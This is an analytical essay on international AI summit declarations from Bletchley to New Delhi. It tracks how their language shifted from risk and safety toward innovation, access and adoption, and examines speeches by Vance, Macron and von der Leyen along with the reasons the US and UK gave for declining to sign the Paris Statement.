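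Like the others, the statement is not legally binding. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), which records EU member states' approval of the statement, classifies it as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument.

The third of six "main priorities" is "making innovation in AI thrive" by creating the right conditions and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". The wording is ambiguous, since it could mean that market concentration drives the recovery. The French translation, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), uses "soutenant ainsi" ("thereby supporting"), which makes clear that innovation without concentration is meant to help industry recover and develop.

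The word "recovery" implies that something has been lost, so it fits the worries of countries whose industries have declined better than those of countries still building them up. This is perhaps the closest any of the summit texts comes to the language of national advantage, though it names no country and mentions no race. The warning about market concentration also conflicts with a simple pro-industry agenda, since the largest AI developers have the most to lose from it.

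The Paris statement mentions growth only once, compared with twice in the Bletchley Declaration. The mention comes in its fourth priority, which is to encourage uses of AI that improve work and deliver "opportunity for sustainable growth".

The main change in the Paris statement is its treatment of risk. It does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, biological weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control. It uses the word "risk" once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which roughly means false and misleading content. It also does not mention the thresholds, although ministers had planned to have proposals ready before this summit.

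Near its end, the Paris Statement still affirms that harnessing AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety", which is the argument of paragraph 1 of the Bletchley Declaration. But it has no equivalent of Bletchley's paragraph 3, which treated the risks as urgent in their own right, so a government could drop a costly safety measure without contradicting anything it signed in Paris.

The argument that survives in the Paris statement, that AI's benefits depend on "trust and safety", may be narrower than it looks. Technology companies use that phrase for the teams that police content on their platforms, and the promises in the same paragraph are about information integrity and transparency. But the statement's next sentence commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", which suggests a wider meaning. Both readings fit,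 and the wording may not reflect a choice between them.

The commendation lets signatories present Paris as a continuation. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the statement "builds on the work of the Bletchley and Seoul Summit Declarations". There is little sign of this in the text itself, where the signatories praise the earlier summits but only note the voluntary commitments from them. The work did continue outside the text, however. According to the same Australian account, the network of AI safety institutes held its second meeting at the summit, and one strand of the preparations dealt with the scientific report and the companies' commitments. CSIS wrote that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared from the official summit documents". That is too strong a claim about safety as a general aim, but it is close to true of the dangers that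 had led to the summits.

### The other new subjects in Paris

The Paris statement added more about the public interest than about innovation. It uses "public interest" five times and "innovation" three times, and its most concrete announcement was a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". The platform is meant to support open data and models, computing power, training and technical help for projects that serve the public. According to the French text, the founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Italy approved the statement but reserved the right to decide later about the platform because too few details were available.

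The Paris statement also covers energy and jobs. It welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and supports a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. It describes the Paris discussion of AI and energy as the first at a summit, although the Seoul ministerial statement had already asked developers to consider their use of energy and other resources.

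They also reaffirmed a commitment to two United Nations bodies, an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). Governments had already agreed to it in a 2024 UN text, so the Paris summit deserves only a little of the credit.

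Several subjects in the Paris statement, such as rising energy demand, disrupted jobs and a market run by a few companies, are risks of AI, although the signatories did not call them that. The statement therefore seems to shift attention from dangerous capabilities to social and economic problems, more than from risk to growth. Critics who cared most about catastrophe had reason to think that addressing these problems was no substitute for addressing dangerous capabilities.

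### The leaked draft of 30 January

The news site Transformer obtained a draft of the AI Action Summit statement dated 30 January 2025 and published it in full in *Leaked*. The draft is almost identical to the final text, with differences such as the number of participating countries, which was still "XX". The version that EU governments received on 7 February has a sentence about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" that is in neither the earlier draft nor the final text. The passages on innovation, risk and safety are the same in all three versions.

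This makes the Paris draft very different from the one that leaked before Bletchley. In October 2023, governments were still negotiating how alarming the Bletchley text should be. The Paris draft contained nothing alarming by the end of January 2025.

The draft had dropped the dangers at least eleven days before anyone gave a speech in Paris, so the speeches did not remove them. The new American administration had been in office for ten days when the organisers dated the draft, and they may have been trying to please it, but they kept the language on inclusivity, diversity and sustainability, which they would surely have cut first for that purpose. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests.

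No earlier draft is public, so it is unclear whether the organisers proposed a passage on frontier AI, or whether any government asked for one and was refused.

### The New Delhi Declaration

Press reports gave different totals for the endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, mostly because the list kept growing. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total at 88 when the text came out, late on Saturday 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing it to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Embassy of India, Belgrade's copy of the official text, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. All are countries except the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural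 Development, a UN agency.

Every Bletchley country except Nigeria and Türkiye is on the embassy's list. So are Russia, Iran and Cuba.

The New Delhi declaration is organised around seven themes, one of which is "Economic Growth and Social Good". It says that the wide adoption of AI has an "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development". It calls for computing power and other AI resources to be affordable, so that all countries can develop and use AI "for the benefit of their citizens". The Bletchley Declaration expressed hope that AI would do good in health, education and clean energy, while the New Delhi text puts more emphasis on giving people access to the technology. It insists on "respecting national sovereignty", but still describes no country as leading or winning.

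On severe risk there is nothing. The nearest passage comes under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", and one of its phrases has a close relative in the fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration:

- In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent".
- In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

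The resemblance may be a coincidence, but "risks" have become "security aspects", and the urgency and actions are gone. An AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, described the declaration as cautious about safety risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of these.

The New Delhi declaration still argues that AI's benefits depend on safety, though it uses "secure" in place of "safe". It describes secure and reliable AI as "foundational to building trust" and to getting the most out of the technology. Like the Paris text, it does not separately state that the dangers matter for their own sake.

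The undertakings are very light. In about 890 words, the signatories use "voluntary" ten times and "take note" six times, including of a charter on spreading AI resources, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions. Their firmest undertaking is to "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", which a government could hardly fail to do.

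The Seoul leaders wrote that they were building on Bletchley, and the Paris signatories commended it, but the New Delhi text does not mention Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) found it striking that the text also omits the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, even though the dialogue was due to start only five months later.

One explanation is the size of the group. Sharma (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, argued that getting 89 parties to agree made the seven themes "broad and generic". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher. She told AFP that the wide endorsement, especially by the United States after it declined to sign in Paris, marked the agenda as one approved by AI companies. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) was more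 hopeful and took the American endorsement as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules.

The number of countries endorsing the New Delhi text explains its vague wording, but not the absence of the word "risk". Twenty-six of them, including the United States, China and India, had accepted the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm in 2023. A sentence reaffirming that warning would have been vague enough for most diplomatic purposes. Either some governments no longer wanted it, or the Indian hosts never proposed it. The revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February, Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost word for word the final text, so the warning was already missing before the last week or so of the talks.

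### Repeating the word count

The table below extends the earlier Bletchley count to all five texts. The count covers only the body of each text, not titles, headings, annexes or lists of signatories. The count for "innovation" includes "innovative" and "pro-innovation". The figures in brackets are uses per 1,000 words, to allow for the texts' different lengths.

| Word | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
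|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 22 (12.4) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| safe, safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 25 (14.1) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
| frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 13 (7.3) | 0 | 0 |
| innovation | 2 (1.8) | 5 (7.3) | 7 (4.0) | 3 (3.8) | 4 (4.5) |
| opportunity | 3 (2.6) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 1 (1.1) |
| growth | 2 (1.8) | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 1 (1.1) |
| *Length in words* | *1,135* | *682* | *1,770* | *796* | *890* |

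Adjusted for length, the Paris Statement uses the word "risk" over 90% less often than the Bletchley Declaration. The combined frequency of "innovation", "opportunity" and "growth" barely changed, from 6.2 per 1,000 words in the Bletchley Declaration to 6.3 in the Paris Statement, as "innovation" became more common and the other two less common. By this measure, the two texts differ almost entirely in how often they mention risk.

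The counts are small, so one more use of "growth" would have raised the Paris figure by 1.3. The results also depend on which words are counted. The Paris text also contains "industrial recovery" and "productivity", and including them raises its figure to 8.8. Including "prosperity" raises Bletchley's to 7.0. This widens the gap, but it is still very small compared with the fall in "risk".

The result is less certain for New Delhi. The original three words give a figure of 6.7, which again suggests little change since Bletchley. But the signatories' most common word for progress was "adoption", which they used five times for the spread of AI and which the Bletchley governments never used. Including it raises the figure to 12.4, nearly double. So by 2026 governments had dropped risk and written considerably more about putting AI to use.

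The count also helps date the change. CEPA's *AI Summitry* describes New Delhi as "the culmination of a gradual shift" that had begun with Seoul. The figures for "risk" support this if the Seoul leaders' declaration is used for Seoul, because they then fall steadily from one summit to the next. The Seoul ministers' statement, which has the broader membership and was supposed to deal with the details, fits the claim poorly. Its figures for "risk", "safe" and "frontier" are all close to Bletchley's, and its descriptions of danger are sharper. On this evidence, the change was sudden, with the language of severe risk at its strongest in May 2024 and gone by the following January.

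### Order and prominence

The Paris statement mentions economic growth later than the Bletchley Declaration does, a difference that word counts don't capture. The Bletchley Declaration opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and reaches economic growth in its third sentence. The Paris statement opens with the public interest and the digital divide, meaning unequal access to technology. Its list of priorities puts accessibility first and safe, trustworthy AI second, ahead of both innovation and growth.

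Innovation did gain status, however. It was a declared goal in Seoul and a declared priority in Paris, where it had a line of its own. The count doesn't show this because a word in a list of priorities and a passing mention are weighted equally.

Safety, by contrast, became less prominent in the Paris and New Delhi texts. The Bletchley Declaration states in its second sentence that AI must be safe for people to benefit from it, while the Paris Statement makes this claim in its second-to-last paragraph. Passages on risk fill about half of the Bletchley text, even without the mixed fifth paragraph, but only part of one sentence in the Paris text. About a tenth of the New Delhi text covers security, and much of that describes a voluntary library of tools.

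The position of the passages therefore supports the count, with one correction. Innovation ranked higher in the Paris text than in the Bletchley Declaration but did not take up much more space. Most of the space previously given to risk went to access, energy, work and the public interest.

### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit, themed "Bridging Innovation and Trust", in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes two priorities as complementary: seizing AI's opportunities for prosperity and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". CEPA expects the United Arab Emirates to be involved in the sixth summit, in 2028.

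The word "safe" is back, at least in the host's plans, and the pairing resembles the "inter-related goals" of Seoul. The Swiss announcement does not mention frontier AI or severe risk, but the organisers say the framework is open enough to respond to developments in the field. The thresholds that ministers planned in 2024 would be an obvious place to start.

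## What governments said in Paris and how observers read the change

The Paris Statement says very little about either severe risk or national advantage. The summit's reputation for putting competition ahead of safety comes mostly from speeches, investment announcements and two governments' refusal to sign. The most quoted speech came from one of those governments.

### Vance on safety and opportunity

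JD Vance, the American vice-president, addressed the summit on 11 February 2025, three weeks after taking office. Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, told his audience that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", and not the safety theme that had given the first summit its name. He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
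- "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a tool for censorship.
- AI would create jobs in the United States and make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

Vance thought AI could bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, but only if overregulation did not deter innovators from taking risks. This nearly reverses paragraph 1 of the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments affirmed in 2023 that AI should be safe so that people could realise its benefits. Someone could hold both positions, since a company can build a safe system without a law requiring it, but they would push a government drafting such a law in opposite directions.

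He also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, politicians should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. The question is fair, because a large company can pay legal costs that would bankrupt a start-up. It is a weaker objection to the Bletchley text, in which governments placed a special responsibility on the developers of frontier AI. Those developers are mostly the incumbents, and rules for them alone would leave most start-ups unaffected.

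Vance used the word "safety" five times. In four of them he set the subject aside or cast doubt on it, including in the much-quoted line that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, he conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window, but focus matters". He also promised to protect American chips and AI from theft, and to stop adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". So he took some dangerous capabilities seriously, at least when adversaries might obtain them. He said nothing about people losing control of AI, or about accidents at American companies.

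### The French and European investments

The evening before, Emmanuel Macron had closed the summit's first day with a speech to investors and entrepreneurs. He announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and declared, "We are back in the race now" (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). All of the money was private, from French and foreign investors, and would arrive over several years. According to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025), most of it would pay for data centres, and between €30 billion and €50 billion would come from the United Arab Emirates. That is between a quarter and nearly half of the total.

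Macron said the total of €109 billion, or about $112 billion, was "at the right scale" beside recent American announcements, allowing for the size of the two markets. He probably had in mind the $500 billion plan led by OpenAI, which the Trump administration had backed the month before. The United States has about five times as many people as France, so the two amounts are similar per person. Both figures were for planned spending.

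On 11 February, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave a larger figure, saying the EU aimed "to mobilise" €200 billion (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and a new EU initiative called InvestAI would add €50 billion. Fortune (2025) reported the same split. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) adds that €20 billion would go to a fund for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

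"Mobilise" is a much weaker word than "spend". The Commission planned to take its initial contribution from existing programmes, such as the research fund Horizon Europe, so at least part of the public money was not new. The French and European totals may also overlap, because both include private investment, so adding them together could count some of the money twice.

### Talk of a race

Von der Leyen used the word "race" four times. She rejected the idea that Europe was too late, since "global leadership is still up for grabs", and wanted it to lead in applying AI in industry. Macron urged European companies to buy European AI, adding that Americans, Chinese and Indians also preferred good solutions from their own countries. Vance did not use the word "race", but he called the United States the leader in AI and said that his administration "plans to keep it that way".

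France and the EU signed the Paris Statement, but the United States, which had spoken most plainly about its own advantage, did not. The statement is therefore hard to read as the official record of a turn to national competition. The Europeans who talked about a race used that language only in their speeches. Ministers at Bletchley had likewise acknowledged their rivalry in public but left it out of the declaration.

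Observers disagreed about how much Vance differed from his hosts. An Associated Press report in The Journal said his remarks "contrasted sharply" with a summit that was largely about disinformation and the public interest. CSIS saw clear agreement between Vance and Macron, with both playing down rights and risks and talking more about opportunity and investment. Its analyst, Laura Caroli, noted that Macron described a European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, rather than fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness, which had been central to EU policy since 2020.

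The AP's description is accurate for the statement and much of the programme, and Caroli's for the leaders' speeches on business. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) describes both, reporting that "tech protectionism" had accompanied the language of inclusion.

On regulation, the Europeans and Vance were further apart. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," Macron told the summit, as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. In his closing address, according to DW, he favoured cutting red tape but also said that trust in AI required regulation. Von der Leyen, who spoke after Vance had left, made a similar case for the AI Act. AI "needs the confidence of people and has to be safe", she said, before promising to make the rules easier to follow. Paragraph 1 of the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris Statement also treat safety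 as a condition of AI's benefits.

The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI between the United States, Europe and China. China signed the Paris statement. PYMNTS reported that China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with other countries on AI security. Vance warned the same audience that partnering with an authoritarian regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

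### Why the United States refused

The American government did not publish its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS wrote that the Americans had "reportedly chafed" at the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, but it fits the administration's other actions, including Vance's complaints about biased AI and European content rules. He wanted international rules that would foster AI and not "strangle" it.

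A dislike of safety language is a less likely explanation, because the text contained very little of it. The commitment to address risks to "information integrity" would probably have annoyed Vance more than the reference to "Trust and Safety", since he had attacked European rules against "so-called misinformation" in his speech.

### Why Britain refused

The British government explained its refusal to sign at more length. A spokesperson told the BBC that Britain had "agreed with much of the leader's declaration", but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street also said the text did not reflect Britain's positions "on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. A spokesman said the refusal was "about our own national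 interest" and not about the United States.

Ministers kept to this account. When asked about it in the House of Lords five months later, Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, replied by letter. She repeated the two complaints almost word for word and pointed out that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit (Twycross, 2025).

The explanation has some support. The Paris Statement leaves out biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, so the complaint about national security was accurate. Three days later the British government renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that it cared about the subject. PYMNTS reported a British government source as saying that the French approach differed from that of the 2023 summit and that Britain had objected to specific language it could not get changed.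 The wording indeed barely changed after the draft of 30 January.

Some observers were unconvinced by the British government's reasons for not signing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data wondered whether Britain was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain "should strongly consider also declining".

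Britain's later behaviour gives the sceptics their best evidence. In February 2026 it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which has nothing on severe risk and should have failed the same test. The United States endorsed it too, and the two countries have made the same decision on all five main summit texts. This does not prove that one was following the other, since they are close allies and three of the decisions came under previous governments in both countries. But national security concerns alone cannot explain why Britain rejected the Paris text and accepted the Indian one.

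The Americans and the British refused to sign the statement for different reasons. The Americans reportedly found it too multilateral, while the British wanted it to be clearer about global governance. Changes that satisfied the British might well have made the text worse for the Americans.

### Harris in London, Vance in Paris

Vance's speech is better compared with one by Kamala Harris, his predecessor as vice-president, than with the Bletchley Declaration, because one politician can say things that 28 governments could never agree on. Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) warned of cyber-attacks and biological weapons that could endanger humanity's existence. She argued that other harms could feel just as "existential" to their victims, such as an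 older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.

| Subject | Harris, November 2023 | Vance, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk" | some concerns remain, but the focus should be on opportunity |
| Regulation and innovation | it is a "false choice" to pick one, and governments "must do both" | overregulation could prevent an industrial revolution |
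| Large AI companies | without oversight, some put profit before the public | some want safety rules that protect their own position |
| American leadership | American policies should be "a model for global policy" | the most powerful systems should be built in America, with American chips |
| Other countries | the US will work with them on new rules and norms | the US wants partners, but will not accept "tightening the screws" on its companies |

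Harris called AI's benefits "immense" and talked about new medicines, better harvests and progress on climate change. She used the word "opportunity" four times, though only two of those uses were about what AI itself could bring. Vance used it three times in a longer speech. Harris also wanted Congress to pass laws that would strengthen safety "without stifling innovation".

Both vice-presidents distrusted large technology companies, but Harris thought the companies would neglect the public if governments left them alone, while Vance thought they would use governments to shut out competitors. Both dangers are real, and a well-designed safety law would have to guard against both.

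Harris and Vance both also offered American policy as an example for other countries. Harris hoped they would adopt the Biden administration's safeguards, and Vance invited them to follow a model with few restrictions, "if it makes sense for your nations".

### What was new in Paris

American officials were already talking about leadership in 2023. Before Harris travelled to Britain, her press secretary said in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (Allen, 2023) that the trip would advance the administration's "global leadership on Artificial Intelligence". The White House fact sheet for the visit, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (American Presidency Project, 2023), described its measures as a demonstration of "U.S. leadership on AI". The measures included the American AI Safety Institute, draft rules for the government's own use of AI and an agreement on military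 AI that 30 other countries had joined.

Harris and Vance meant different things by leadership, though. The Washington Times (2023) summed up Harris's message as a promise to lead in setting international rules. Many countries can share good rules, and the leader gains if others copy them. Vance was talking about chips, models and factories, where one country's lead is another's disadvantage. The Biden administration had also pursued that kind of lead when it tightened restrictions on chip sales to China two weeks before Bletchley. Harris did not mention the restrictions in London. The policy was older than the Paris summit, but no American leader had made it the main message at one of these meetings before.

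A change of government cannot explain the Europeans' shift, because von der Leyen and Macron already held the same offices in 2023. At Bletchley, the French economy minister was already worried about American dominance. But in 2023 a Commission vice-president said she had come to "sell" the AI Act, whereas in 2025 von der Leyen promoted gigafactories and promised to cut red tape. She still defended the Act, but no longer presented it as the main thing Europe had to offer.

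The open dismissal of severe risk was also new, and Vance was not the first to express it. Transformer reported before the summit that Anne Bouverot, who organised it for Macron, had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. In November 2023, by contrast, the French presidency had welcomed a cycle of work on the dangers of certain frontier models. Vance was more moderate than Bouverot in one respect, since he objected to the attention safety received but did not deny that the dangers existed.

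Vance also broke with the American position at Bletchley by threatening allies. Gina Raimondo had acknowledged the rivalry between nations there but called for global solutions. Vance told friendly governments that America "cannot and will not accept" tighter rules for its technology companies, which gave countries considering such rules a reason to expect retaliation.

### A welcome break

Some American commentators were delighted. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the speech a "significant departure" from earlier summits, whose tone and recommendations it described as "pessimistic and foreboding". The institute's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* attributes this judgement to Adam Thierer, a senior fellow there. Thierer thought the Biden administration's policy had been "fundamentally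 fear-based", and that Europe's layers of regulation had left it without leading technology companies. In his view, a country that held back its own firms would leave the field to autocracies like China.

Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, likewise welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Thierer is right that American policy changed abruptly. The new administration had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in its first week, and Vance presented the change abroad. Thierer's description of the earlier summits is much less accurate. Some campaigners wanted to pause AI development, but the governments at Bletchley did not ask for this, and their declaration opened with AI's opportunities. Harris had also rejected the idea that protecting the public meant giving up innovation.

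The claim that Vance "reset" the global discussion is also questionable, because the Paris text had lost its warnings before he spoke and kept language that his administration reportedly disliked. Better evidence for a reset came a year later in New Delhi, when the United States endorsed a declaration with much about adopting AI and nothing about severe risk. But the Indian hosts had their own reasons to favour access and development, and it is unclear how much Vance influenced them.

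### A wasted opportunity

People who worked on AI safety saw a break too, and most regretted it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the leaked draft was "a wasted opportunity to build upon the historic progress" of Bletchley and Seoul. Bradley complained that it had nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems. An anonymous governance expert wanted governments to say they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work) within a few years. All of them were commenting on the draft, which was almost the same as the final text.

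Many others shared their disappointment. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Computer Weekly that the statement failed to build on earlier safety commitments and offered no way to hold companies accountable for harm. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

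Critics disagreed about the summit. Nick Moës of The Future Society, another AI governance group, called the observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", but he wanted stronger action on systemic risks. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, told Computer Weekly that the new institutions and their funding were "far more important than the communique", and that the summit's real success was to present AI as a public good. On his reading, the focus in Paris moved from safety to who owns and controls the technology, more than to growth.

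Bradley's criticism compares the Paris text with more than the Bletchley Declaration, because the 2023 agreement on government testing was not in the declaration either. A fair comparison would therefore include everything that happened around the Paris summit. About a week before the summit, Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred contributors published the first full International AI Safety Report. According to CSIS, many companies had also produced the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. Researchers discussed loss of control at side events.

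This evidence shows that safety work continued, but it does not answer the complaint about governments. CSIS noted that no company used the summit to present its framework and that the discussion of safety had moved to the background. The lack of common risk thresholds, which ministers in Seoul had planned to propose in time for this meeting, is the hardest problem to dismiss. Without them, each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

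### Paris as a continuation

The Australian government said that the Paris Statement builds on Bletchley and Seoul, and some facts support this. The countries were largely the same, the safety institutes met again, and the signatories commended the earlier summits. But Australia has signed every text, so it has an obvious interest in presenting them as a series. Britain, which started the series but refused to sign the Paris Statement, said through an unnamed source that the approach had changed.

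EGE (2026), a report from a French school of economic intelligence, also describes the Paris summit as "dans le prolongement" (a continuation) of the first two. But in the next sentence it attributes a separate message to the third summit, the worldwide acceleration of AI research. The report therefore supports continuity only in the sense nobody disputes, that one meeting followed another.

Von der Leyen opened by calling Paris "the third Summit on AI safety" and said that the earlier meetings had laid the groundwork. "Together, we built a shared consensus that AI will be safe," she said, adding that it was now time for action. In her account, governments could move on because they had already dealt with safety.

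The Bletchley Declaration does not support that account. Its signatories affirmed only that AI *should* be safe and resolved to continue safety research. Von der Leyen presented this aim as a prediction. She also noted that three new generations of more powerful models had appeared since the first summit, and that some people expected AI to approach human reasoning within a year. Both were reasons to think that safety work had become more urgent.

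### A change that began before Paris

Governments may also have been following a wider change of mood, which would make Paris neither a sudden break nor a simple continuation. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, by Héctor Pérez-Urbina of the University of Cambridge, takes this view and describes a move "from safety to action" after the launch of ChatGPT. He thinks that the Seoul summit "subtly foreshadowed" this move by adding innovation to the agenda, and that Paris then "solidified" it. He sees a real change in Paris, so citing him for continuity would overstate his point.

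Pérez-Urbina's own data come from business leaders. He chose 14 articles, blog posts and book chapters published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of seven technology executives and investors. He coded their sentences for signs of excessive faith in technology, such as visions of utopia, and for signs of the opposite, such as proposals for non-technical solutions. He weighted the codes, adjusted for each text's length and subtracted the second total from the first, so a positive score meant that faith in technology outweighed doubt.

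The scores rose over time for five of the seven authors, and four of those five also became more one-sided. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or proposed a technical fix. The remaining text acknowledged no risks.

In 2020 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, wrote that good regulatory frameworks would "consider safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". In a text for the Paris summit, he wrote that successful policy "addresses risks, without stymying innovation". His score went from slightly sceptical to strongly enthusiastic between the two texts.

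Two texts per person are too few to establish a trend, as Pérez-Urbina cautions, because a person may have written them for different audiences. He also picked the people who had written the most on the subject, so they may not be typical of the industry. His account of governments is background to his analysis, not a result of it. He writes that the Trump administration's approach "garnered international support" in Paris, which is half true at best. European leaders shared its enthusiasm for investment, but they defended their rules and signed a statement that the administration rejected.
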